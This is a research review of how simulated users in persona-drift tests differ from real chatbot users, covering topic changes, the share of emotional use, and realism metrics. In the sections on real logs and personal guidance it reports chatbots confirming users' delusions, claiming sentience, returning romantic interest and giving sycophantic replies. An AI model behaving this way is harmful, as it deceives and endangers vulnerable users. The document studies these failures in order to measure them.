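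*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 40.4% of user messages in multi-turn WildChat conversations, or 55% of follow-ups, were new requests. Its coding is much looser, since it counts a question that comes after "hi" as a new request, and also a second phrase to translate into the same dialect. ThoughtTrace participants also had less reason to change topic within a chat, because they had ten minutes for a task they had chosen in advance and could open a new chat whenever they liked.

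Suh and Chang counted conversations instead of messages, and coded 14.2% of conversations in WildChat, 16.7% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 15.7% in ShareGPT as containing at least one completely new request. These shares are probably low because many conversations in the public logs are a single exchange, which cannot include a change of topic.

Another measure is how many messages can be answered without the rest of the conversation. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify user messages from conversations of five to ten rounds and found that 36.4% could. This figure doesn't measure how often users change topic, since someone who asks six separate questions about Roman roads has written six self-contained messages on one subject. The researchers also read 50 conversations themselves. Some users posted a text and then asked about it, some asked a series of loosely related questions, and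 some worked step by step on one thing, such as a piece of faulty code. A simulator with one goal and 15 turns to fill will mostly produce step-by-step conversations.

There is no good figure for how often people return to an earlier topic. Jin and colleagues' labeller was given only two neighbouring messages at a time. If someone asks about a tax form, then a pasta recipe, then the tax form again, the labeller will probably count both the recipe and the return to the tax form as new requests. Huang and colleagues found that 40% of user messages referred to nothing earlier than the exchange just before, but a message that refers further back doesn't necessarily return to a topic the user had left.

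### Measuring topic changes in both sets

Researchers comparing topic changes in synthetic and real dialogues have to use the same definition and detection method for both. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) quotes a simple definition, which is whether the user's current message changes the topic compared with the preceding turns. It is harder to decide what counts as a topic. *Twists and Turns* (2026) instructs a language model to mark a new segment when the topic, task, question or piece of work changes, and to ignore changes of tone, follow-up questions and short detours that return to the same point. It also counts every new experiment as a new piece of work, even on the same subject. That rule suits a benchmark on exploration tasks, but it would register constant topic changes in an ordinary debugging session.

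Simpler methods are less reliable. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* groups consecutive prompts that share uncommon words and starts a new segment when a longer prompt shares none. This produced about 395,000 segments, averaging fewer than three prompts each. But the procedure never splits sessions of ten or fewer prompts, so it can't detect a change of topic in most conversations people have. *TRACE* (2026) converts messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and treats a similarity below about 0.6 as a change of topic. It also looks for phrases such as "on a different topic", so a simulator that announces each change would appear to switch more often than a person who just types the next question.

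A language model with written instructions therefore seems the best choice, as long as two people label a few hundred of the same messages to measure how often it errs. It should use only the user's messages, as in *Twists and Turns*, so that differences between the assistants' replies don't affect the labels. It also needs a list of the topics already raised in the conversation, so that it can label each follow-up as continuing the current topic, returning to an earlier one or starting a new one.

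The rates to compare are per turn:

s(t) = topic changes at turn t / conversations that reached turn t.

The share of conversations that contain a topic change is misleading when conversation lengths differ. If users changed topic in one of every six follow-ups, 42% of four-turn conversations would contain a change, compared with 92% of 15-turn conversations. Per-turn rates don't remove survivorship bias, because people who reach turn 12 may differ from those who left at turn 3. It is therefore best to compare dialogues of similar length.

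### One assigned topic and two models left talking

By the same arithmetic, only about 8% of real 15-turn conversations would stay on one topic throughout. The true share is likely higher, because Jin and colleagues found that extensions of the current task become more common later in a conversation. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, assigned each simulated user a single topic. *Beyond Continuity* notes that research on multi-turn conversation commonly assumes one coherent topic.

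Changes of topic probably matter a good deal for drift. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the user's latest message was the main influence on the reply. It accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the reply was, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved from its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation were associated with replies in the assistant's usual character. A user who interrupts a conversation about loneliness to ask how long rice keeps in the fridge would presumably bring the model back to that character, at least for that reply. A test without such interruptions may exaggerate how long drift lasts.

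For coding sessions, the error could go in the other direction. A simulated programmer with an assigned coding topic never asks whether the model minds being corrected, but a real one might, and drift appeared after messages of that kind. A researcher could settle some of this by inserting an unrelated practical question at turn 8 of finished dialogues, resuming the original conversation at turn 9, and comparing the drift with that in the uninterrupted versions.

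A further difficulty is that two models left talking without outside input tend to settle into a recurring state. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial subjects, usually for 20 turns. They represented the meaning of each reply as numbers, as *TRACE* does, subtracted the average for the subject, and found that each model's debates ended in a region of their own. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own (in squared distances). The pattern remained when both copies had the neutral role of a discussant, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

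Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, a term for states towards which a system moves from many starting points. They also cite an earlier finding from Anthropic that in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude, the models went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies, and the effect builds up over many turns.

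It is uncertain how far this carries over to drift tests. A user simulator has a persona and a goal, while neither copy in those conversations was playing a user who wanted something. The copies' replies had also become alike in style and content by the end, which can happen without leaving the assistant character. But a simulator that isn't allowed to say goodbye has to keep talking after its goal is met, which makes its situation rather like that of two models with nothing to do. Lu and colleagues saw drift with all three of their simulators, so the habits of one simulator can't explain it, though the target model's own tendencies were present in every pairing.

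Researchers can check the transcripts by measuring how similar user messages from dialogues on many topics are to one another at turn 2 and again at turn 15, then doing the same for real sessions of that length. If the simulated users' messages grow more alike across topics and the real users' messages don't, the late turns depend more on the pair of models than on the assigned topics, and the drift measured in those turns may never occur with a person.

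## Emotional content and role-play

Half of the dialogues in Lu and colleagues' test are therapy-like conversations or philosophical discussions about AI, the kinds in which a model seems most likely to leave its assistant character. Such conversations make up a much smaller share of general-purpose chatbot use. Estimates of that share vary with the product, what researchers treat as emotional, and whether they count people, conversations or messages.

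### How common emotional use is

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) starts from about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025. A model first removed those meant to produce a text, such as a blog post or a story, then selected those in which people sought counselling, coaching, relationship advice, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. It selected 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample, mostly for relationship advice or coaching. Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to Claude's training to discourage it.

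The filters lower the figure for role-play in particular. A role-play conversation counted only if the user had written at least four messages, and requests for stories didn't count. The 2.9% might therefore exclude someone who becomes attached to a character while spending weeks writing a screenplay with a chatbot. The labels also contain errors. In a check of 100 conversations, people and the model agreed on the type 84.3% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025).

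A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put the figure at about 6%, but it used a different definition, counting any conversation in which someone asked what to do in their personal life, including about a job offer or a debt. Relationships accounted for 12% of these conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations, so the higher figure doesn't show that emotional use has doubled.

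Most figures for ChatGPT count messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* separates relationships and personal reflection from games and role-play. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* uses a much wider category, "expressing", for everything that is neither a question nor a task. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* defines it as expressing views or feelings without seeking information or action, which presumably includes a thank-you or a joke. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of serious trouble as shares of both weekly users and messages.

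| Product | What counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | counselling, coaching, relationship advice, companionship, role-play | conversations | 2.9% |
| Claude, 2025 | companionship and role-play only | conversations | under 0.5% |
| Claude, 2026 | asking what to do in one's personal life | conversations | about 6% |
| ChatGPT | "expressing" | usage | 11% |
| ChatGPT | relationships and personal reflection | messages | 1.9% |
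| ChatGPT | games and role-play | messages | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | possible heightened attachment to the chatbot | weekly users; messages | 0.15%; 0.03% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | possible psychosis or mania | weekly users; messages | 0.07%; 0.01% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | possible suicidal intent (for messages, implicit signs too) | weekly users; messages | 0.15%; 0.05% |

The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages because one message in a week is enough for a user to count. The gap also gives a rough idea of how affected people write. Let u be the share of users who show the signs, m the share of messages that do, and r the number of messages an affected user sends relative to the average user. The fraction of affected users' own messages that show the signs is then

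m / (u × r).

About one in seven messages from users with signs of psychosis or mania shows those signs if these users write as much as everyone else, and one in twenty if they write three times as much. These estimates are rough because the inputs are rounded to one digit and OpenAI may apply different thresholds to users and to messages. Still, most of what these users type in a week seems to show no sign of a crisis.

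Surveys of people give much higher figures still. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship and 52% of American teenagers regularly did so. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 0.5% because the surveys cover every product and count people rather than conversations. An adult who has had one companionable chat is included in the 16%, even if all their other chats were about work.

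None of these sources measures time spent. If companionship and role-play conversations were 0.5% of the total but ten times as long as the rest, they would account for nearly 5% of messages and perhaps a similar share of hours.

The share is presumably far higher on products built for companionship or role-play, because that is what people use them for. Anthropic warns that its findings may not carry over to such platforms, so a developer testing a model for a companion app can't assume the 2.9% applies. These platforms can be large, and Moore and colleagues cite more than 40 million users for Replika, a companion app. Lu and colleagues' test would have too little emotional attachment and fiction for a companion app, since none of its four scenarios is role-play. It also has too much distress to match the use of a general assistant.

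Role-play also makes drift harder to measure. A model may speak as a weary pirate because the user asked it to. A drift score that counts this as a departure from the assistant character will be high for any companion product, even if the model drops the persona as soon as the user wants a straight answer.

### Severe cases in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked through 1.5 million Claude conversations for serious cases of what they call disempowerment potential. This is a conversation's potential to lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. According to Anthropic's summary, the conversations come from one week in December 2025. After a filter removed purely technical ones, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each from "none" to "severe".

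The most common severe form of disempowerment potential was reality distortion, in which the chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe distortion of value judgements occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe distortion of actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild forms of all three each occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Overall rates of disempowerment potential ranged from near zero in software development to about 9.5% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

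This is close to a deployment rate for the worst replies that drift tests are designed to detect, but it doesn't estimate drift because the ratings apply to whole conversations. A model that flatters a user's theory in its first reply counts the same as one that starts out sceptical and gives in at turn 40. Anthropic also notes that the study measures the potential for harm and does not confirm that harm occurred.

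Rates this low are very sensitive to classifier errors. Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The measured rate will be 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, and ten of every eleven flags will be false. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures and accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases.

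### Why tests contain so much distress

A test that copied the deployment mix would hardly ever include severe cases. Lu and colleagues ran about 1,200 conversations per target model. A random deployment sample of that size would contain 0.9 conversations with severe reality distortion on average, and 40% of such samples would contain none. Collecting 100 such conversations would require sampling about 130,000.

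A low rate can still mean many people. Sharma and colleagues mention more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.07% of that is over half a million people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test can reasonably concentrate on them.

If a test oversamples emotional and philosophical conversations, its average doesn't describe deployment. Suppose a model drifts in 2% of coding and writing conversations and 30% of emotional and philosophical ones. A test divided evenly between the two groups gives an average of 16%, but if only 3% of deployment sessions belong to the second group, the deployment average is 2.8%. Reweighting can correct this when the shares are known, but it can't correct the mix within a category. Most emotional conversations on Claude are about coaching or relationship advice, so a set of dialogues with people in crisis would still misrepresent emotional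 use after a researcher reduced its weight to 2.9%.

A test made of hard cases can still show whether a model has improved. OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to go wrong and warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. After an update to GPT-5, the share of undesired replies on its mental-health test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies in such conversations fell by 65% in production. For suicide and self-harm, the drop was 61% on the test and an estimated 65% in production. For emotional reliance, it was 94% on the test and an estimated 80% or so in production. In all three areas, the test and production results moved in the same direction, and the relative drops were roughly similar.

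### What 19 real logs contain

The Stanford logs show the rare cases in detail. Moore and colleagues recruited people through a survey about harm from chatbots, which was open from September 2025 to January 2026. They advertised it on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people emotionally harmed by chatbot use, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers dropped logs without evidence of delusions, so the remaining 19 illustrate delusional conversations but cannot be used to estimate how common they are. Where the model is known, most messages are from chats with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

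The team read through the logs, drafted 53 codes and reduced them to 28. Each code describes something a single message can contain, such as a user's declaration of love or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. The team then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score, from 0 to 10, how well each code fitted each of the 391,562 messages, given the three messages before it. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

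To check Gemini's labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. Gemini's agreement with the majority of the human coders was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders' agreement with each other was 0.613 on a similar scale, so Gemini did nearly as well as a person on a task that people also find difficult. But half of the messages were ones Gemini had already flagged. Among the 280 random messages, Gemini marked 49 as matches, but the coders confirmed only 19 of those and found 6 that it had missed. Gemini therefore marked about twice as many matches as the coders did, so the percentages from the full logs may be a good deal too high, though the error differs from code to code.

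With that caution in mind, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. At least 15 of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user message expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This fits Lu and colleagues' experiments, where the user's latest message had a strong influence.

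Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message with romantic interest as after one without it, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its sentience. The regression controls for how far through the conversation a message comes. At any given point, such as halfway, the number of messages left is proportional to the total length, so the result mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. This could be because romance prolongs conversations or because long conversations have more time to become romantic. Either way, a drift test that caps dialogues at 15 turns will under-represent this material.

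The sample is also narrower than the number of messages suggests. One participant's logs contain 31% of them, and two participants' logs contain 48%.

Two of the Stanford researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69, which is about 0.02% of all messages, or 0.035% of user messages if users wrote half of the total. OpenAI's figure for ordinary ChatGPT traffic is higher, at 0.05%. The Stanford team's strict cutoff and manual check probably removed cases that OpenAI's broader category includes, since people recruited because a chatbot had harmed them are unlikely to express suicidal thoughts less often than the average user. A researcher who sets the share of suicidal messages in a synthetic set therefore has to use the same definition as the source of the target figure.

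### How tests script distressed users

Moore and colleagues mention several tests with simulated users in distress. One is Spiral-Bench, which Samuel Paech, a co-author of the Stanford study, released in 2025 to examine whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking. In such tests, the designer typically decides in advance what is wrong with the simulated user.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) ran such a test with Petri. It combined five vulnerabilities, one of them psychosis, with different user intents and ran the resulting profiles against nine chatbots. The profiles were meant as stress tests and, according to the paper, are not calibrated to real patients. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote and reviewed the opening scenarios. A model then wrote each of the teenager's messages based on a planned checkpoint and the chatbot's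 last reply. In separate versions, the teenager accepts or declines help, or accepts or resists a limit.

Clinicians often check the results, but they check different things. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two clinical psychologists rated single messages for distress and delusional content without seeing the rest of the conversation. Their ratings show whether the simulator followed its instructions, but a conversation in which the user grows more desperate at an implausibly steady pace would still pass. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians judged whether replies sounded realistic without knowing which simulator had written them, but they knew that all the replies were simulated. In an early check for the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians found the simulated users highly realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026) warns against relying on such ratings, since clinicians may have talk therapy in mind and people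 are usually much more direct with chatbots.

### Measured and inferred differences

The clearest measured difference between real and synthetic distress comes from *Feel the Difference?* (2025), which compared real cognitive behavioural therapy sessions with human therapists to sessions written by language models. Emotion varied more in the real sessions, both in how pleasant or unpleasant it was and in how agitated the speakers were. The synthetic clients also regulated their emotions better in some respects. Simulated chatbot users may differ from real ones in the same ways, but that is an inference, since people write to a chatbot differently from how they speak to a therapist.

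Mood in real chatbot sessions has been measured only on the user's side. In Claude conversations about personal matters with at least six user messages, Anthropic compared the mood of the user's first three messages with that of the last three. The average rose slightly, the most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon. A simulated user whose despair deepens from turn to turn is therefore unusual, although such users surely exist. Anthropic deliberately did not examine delusions in this study.

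Users also vary in how much they argue, which matters when measuring sycophancy (agreeing or praising too readily). In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of those on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback may not be the whole cause of that gap, but whether a simulator always argues or never does could plausibly change the measured rate by a factor of two.

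The other differences are inferred by comparing what the Stanford logs contain with how test designers write their prompts, without counting the same feature in both.

- **Mundane stretches.** About 85% of user messages in the Stanford logs showed no delusional thinking. Some of them were surely strange in other ways, but one participant had begun by asking for career advice and another by writing a screenplay. A simulator with an assigned disorder has little reason to bring up such things.
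- **Pasted text.** One participant copied a ritual message into many conversations to restore the chatbot's personality, and another supplied a large amount of text about AI consciousness. Lu and colleagues' simulator can't do this, because its prompt limits it to two sentences per message.
- **Relapse.** Many participants went through repeated crises. For the 11 whose logs have dates, the record covers between 346 and 1,006 days. A test that ends after one dialogue can't include someone who calms down, leaves and returns a week later with the same belief.
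- **Contradiction.** One participant brought the chatbot articles and friends' accounts as evidence against its sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. Another called it just an AI and promised to stay in the same message. A persona with one fixed belief is likely to be more consistent than that.

These omissions bias a drift estimate in different directions. Leaving out mundane requests probably makes the test overstate how long drift lasts, just as keeping to one topic does. The lack of pasted rituals and return visits probably makes it understate drift, because both can bring an earlier persona into a new conversation.

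Some of the inferences would be easy to test. Moore and colleagues will not release the full logs, but they have published their annotation tool, so a researcher can apply its 28 codes to synthetic dialogues and compare the rates. If simulated deluded users expressed a delusion in 70% of their messages, compared with 15.5% in the real logs, the gap would be too large for labelling errors to explain.

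## How simulated users behave differently from real ones

Simulated users can behave unlike real people even when a dialogue's topic, length and mood are realistic. Real users seldom praise an answer or promise to follow it, and they often leave out background or type only a few words. These differences could affect drift, because in Lu and colleagues' experiments the user's latest message was the main influence on how assistant-like the reply was.

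### Comparing users on the same tasks

Users with different goals behave differently, so a fair comparison gives real and simulated users the same tasks. Liu and colleagues' evaluation framework, realsim, does this. It uses roughly 1,000 real dialogues across 16 domains, including travel planning, cybersecurity and mental health. Seven simulators received short summaries of the tasks and tried to carry them out in conversation with GPT-4o-mini. One was UserLM. The other six were three general-purpose models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3), each tested both as "a human user" and as a persona invented for the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes.

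The researchers then labelled every dialogue on eight dimensions: what users ask for, what feedback they give, which emotions they express, what they reveal about themselves, what they seem to know, how much they write, how complex their language is and how many errors they make. For the categorical dimensions, they calculated the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the real and simulated category shares.

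Suppose 80% of real users' messages contain no feedback, 5% praise the answer and 15% criticise it, while the shares for simulated users are 45%, 50% and 5%. The differences are 35, 45 and 10 points, which add up to 90. Half of that is 45 points, or 0.45, so 45% of the simulated messages would need a different label for the shares to match. The total is halved because each relabelled message lowers one share and raises another.

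Total variation distance treats all categories as equally far apart. That is reasonable for feedback but not for numbers, since a dialogue of 8 turns is much closer in length to one of 7 than a dialogue of 80 is. For lengths and errors, Liu and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of the same size, a researcher can compute it by sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the differences. If four real dialogues have 4, 4, 6 and 14 turns and four simulated ones have 7 each, the differences are 3, 3, 1 and 7, so the distance is 3.5 turns even though both samples have a mean of 7.

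In the realsim results, some simulated users matched or came close to real users on average but differed in distribution. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of "a human user", averaged 7.01 turns, the same as real users, but its distribution of dialogue lengths was still 0.91 turns away from theirs. GPT-5.2 in the same role had an average error rate of 9.91, compared with 9.17 for real users, but the distance between the two distributions was 4.02, so its errors must have been spread over the dialogues quite differently.

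| User | Words per dialogue | Turns | Feedback distance | Emotion distance | Self-disclosure distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 7.0 | | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, "a human user" | 418 | 7.0 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 524 | 6.3 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, "a human user" | 659 | 5.0 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 7.0 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |
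| Gemma 3, "a human user" | 309 | 4.3 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 |

(The distances are total variation distances in percentage points.)

All six prompted simulators wrote at least twice as much as real users, although their prompt included a note that people tend to be lazy because typing takes effort. Gemma 3 had the lowest total only because its dialogues were short. It wrote about 72 words per turn, compared with 60 for GPT-4o-mini as "a human user" and 21 for real users.

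Simulated users also praised the chatbot much more than real users did, expressed more joy, and said more about their relationships, past and plans. Giving them a persona increased the distance from real users in self-disclosure by about 30 points for all three models. A person with diabetes may ask whether rye bread is all right without mentioning the diabetes, but a simulator given that persona will mention it. The hand-written personas in Lu and colleagues' test are more detailed than these, so their simulated users probably overshare too.

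No simulator was closest to real users on every measure. UserLM was closest in feedback, requests and self-disclosure, while GPT-4o-mini with a persona was closest in number of turns. GPT-5.2 with a persona was slightly closer than UserLM on emotion, but the 0.9-point gap means little. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 4 points between two sets of 1,000 dialogues if all seven emotion labels were equally common, and somewhat less here because some emotions are rare.

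Several features of the comparison affect these numbers. UserLM was trained on WildChat, which also supplied many of the real dialogues. UserLM's 90 words per dialogue are partly due to a filter, recommended by its developers, that rejects messages of more than 25 words. The simulators could not end a dialogue in the first few turns and had to stop by turn 10, so the turn counts are weak evidence of when a simulated user would leave. Liu and colleagues also cut turns irrelevant to the main task, which makes the real users look more focused than they were.

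The real dialogues are also older, and people talking to GPT-3.5 or Vicuna may have had more to complain about than simulated users talking to GPT-4o-mini. This could partly explain why simulated users criticize less, but it can't easily explain why they praise more. The labels for criticism are also less certain than the labels for praise, because the researchers' check of the labelling model included only about 15 cases of explicit negative feedback.

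### Pleasant and wordy

Simulated users were even more agreeable in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which compared 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from simulated users. All the conversations were about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a skill. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and people in 25%. Most people gave no feedback. Simulated users promised to follow the advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people, and wrote 178 tokens per turn instead of 37.

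Most conversations in both groups began with a broad plan and then went into detail (94% for people, 84% for simulated users). In conversations about gifts, however, 55% of simulated users accepted an overview of the options without going deeper into any of them, compared with only 6% of people. The simulated users spoke only to GPT models, while the people spoke to a mixture of models that wrote much longer answers, so the assistants may explain part of the difference in how much users wrote.

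Total variation distance doesn't show whether a simulator leaves out things that people do or adds things that they don't. Mehri and colleagues, who sorted descriptions of users' behaviour into 500 clusters, separated the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)),

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c. The result is large if people often do something that the simulator rarely does. With P and Q swapped, it is large if the simulator often does something that people rarely do. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding tasks, one of the closest matches among the 24 simulators, the values were 0.260 and 0.256, so it left out about as much as it added.

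Gemini reproduced much of what people do when they solve a problem, such as rejecting a proposed fix, asking for an alternative or pointing out a mistake. It did not reproduce their terse, businesslike messages or their orders, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks. This suggests that simulated users can disagree when the task calls for it, but are friendlier about it than people. The friendliness could accumulate over 15 turns, given the earlier finding that conversations between two copies of Claude tended to end in mutual gratitude.

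How realistic a simulated user appears depends heavily on what is compared. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw text of the conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users. Real and simulated users were discussing the same tasks in much the same words, and this hid the differences in how they went about those tasks. A researcher who checks realism by text similarity alone could easily approve a poor simulator.

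### The same assistant for people and simulators

Two studies had people and simulators talk to the same assistant, to avoid comparing conversations with different assistants. Both use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The researchers replaced the simulated customers with people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people recruited to play the customer in all 165 tasks, three per task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The participants were less polite than the simulators, even though they were acting out written instructions and so had less reason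 to get angry than someone about to lose money on a flight.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite phrase | 15% | 49% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with a polite phrase | 20% | 39% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29% | 1% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with uncertain wording | 7% | 15% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
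| Messages with a question | 10% | 19% | Seshadri and colleagues |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human customer typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, failed the identity check at first, and later couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, confirmed the refund method and thanked the agent, all within three turns.

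When the agent pulled up the wrong booking in another task, the real user only repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised and suggested another booking to start with. But simulated users aren't always calm. In a third task, GPT-4o wrote that it might be cursed with bad luck before it had tried giving an email address. Zhou and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate patterns, so the examples don't show how common each reaction is.

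Helpful simulated customers raise the agent's measured success rate. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher rate than people did, while the four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters, including UserLM, produced a lower one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to trouble following complicated instructions rather than to realism. UserLM sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

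These success rates come from an automatic check of the shop's or airline's database. The people who played the customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures. The success rates are therefore good evidence that changing the user changes the outcome, but weaker evidence of how satisfied a customer would be.

### An index of realism and what it hides

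Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

- communication style, such as politeness and message length
- how much information users give and how early
- how they ask for clarification and express doubt
- how they react when things go wrong
- whether the agent succeeds as often as with people on tasks of similar difficulty
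- whether the simulator rates the agent as people do

Each of the four behavioural scores is itself an average over several features. For a feature with the value M among simulated users and H among people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a politeness score of about 48 (100 × 30.6 / 64.3). The best simulator on the whole index, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with each other in the same way scored 92.7, so the gap between simulators and people is much larger than the ordinary variation between groups of people.

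Most of these features are averages over all users, so the index can miss how behaviour varies from person to person. If 15% of customers are polite in every message and the rest never are, the average is the same as if every customer were polite in 15% of messages, but the model would face very different conversations. The score for reactions to problems is also rough, because it counts angry words and changes of plan whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

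The six scores can disagree, too. To compare success rates, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into groups by difficulty and calculated

calibration error = Σ w_b |s_b(simulated) − s_b(human)|,

where s_b is the agent's success rate in group b and w_b is the group's share of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error of 0.081, the same as one group of people compared with another. Yet its overall index was only 60.3, among the lowest, because its style and reactions were so unlike those of people. GPT-5.1 had the most realistic reactions to problems, but an error of 0.172. This is the distinction between predictive realism and the other kinds again. For a drift test, the equivalent of the calibration error would be the gap in drift between simulated and real users, and none of these studies measured that.

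Describing the right behaviour in a prompt doesn't necessarily produce it. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. In 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain wording rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

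### Rankings that change with the task

A simulator that does well in one setting can do badly in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and humanlm-opinion, a small model trained to simulate users, were the closest matches to real users on coding tasks in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, with divergences of 0.246 and 0.247. On Zhou and colleagues' index, they ranked 27th and last out of 31. UserLM was the closest match on writing tasks, but several general-purpose models were closer on coding. Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their measures, since one is based on word counts and the other on classified descriptions of behaviour. Still, a high rank in a published comparison is a poor reason to choose a simulator for testing a different kind of conversation.

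Larger or newer models aren't reliably better at playing users. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on both coding and writing. In Zhou and colleagues' study, more capable GPT models were also more realistic, but this didn't hold reliably in other model families.

Simulators can also be too similar to one another. When Mehri and colleagues compared all 24 with one another, 30% of the pairs had a divergence below 0.10, far less than the distance between any of them and real users. Using three simulators, as Lu and colleagues did, guards against the quirks of any single one. But if all three are too polite and too forthcoming, their agreement doesn't show whether people would have had the same effect on the target model.

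A single simulator's realism also varies by domain. In Liu and colleagues' dialogues about job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or revise something, while GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve a CV. UserLM made more realistic requests but left out the clients and colleagues that real users mentioned. Real users also expressed sadness more often when asking for help with songs and poems than with brand names, and UserLM didn't reproduce that variation. A simulator could match the overall rate of sadness and still put it in the wrong conversations. This could matter for drift, since emotional messages are among those most likely to move a model away from its usual character.

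Even the finding that simulated users are wordier than real ones is not consistent across studies. Seshadri and colleagues found similar numbers of turns and of words per turn for people and simulators, although their tasks came from the same benchmark as Zhou and colleagues'. Researchers more consistently find that simulated users are too polite and lack blunt criticism.

### Predicting the next message

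The comparisons so far cover how closely simulated users resemble real ones as a group. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can write what a particular person wrote next. They took more than 100,000 WildChat conversations, showed a model the person's opening message and the chatbot's reply, and had it write the third message or indicate that the person had left. Because the first two messages were real, the simulated and real users were responding to the same chatbot reply, and no earlier simulated message could have changed the course of the conversation.

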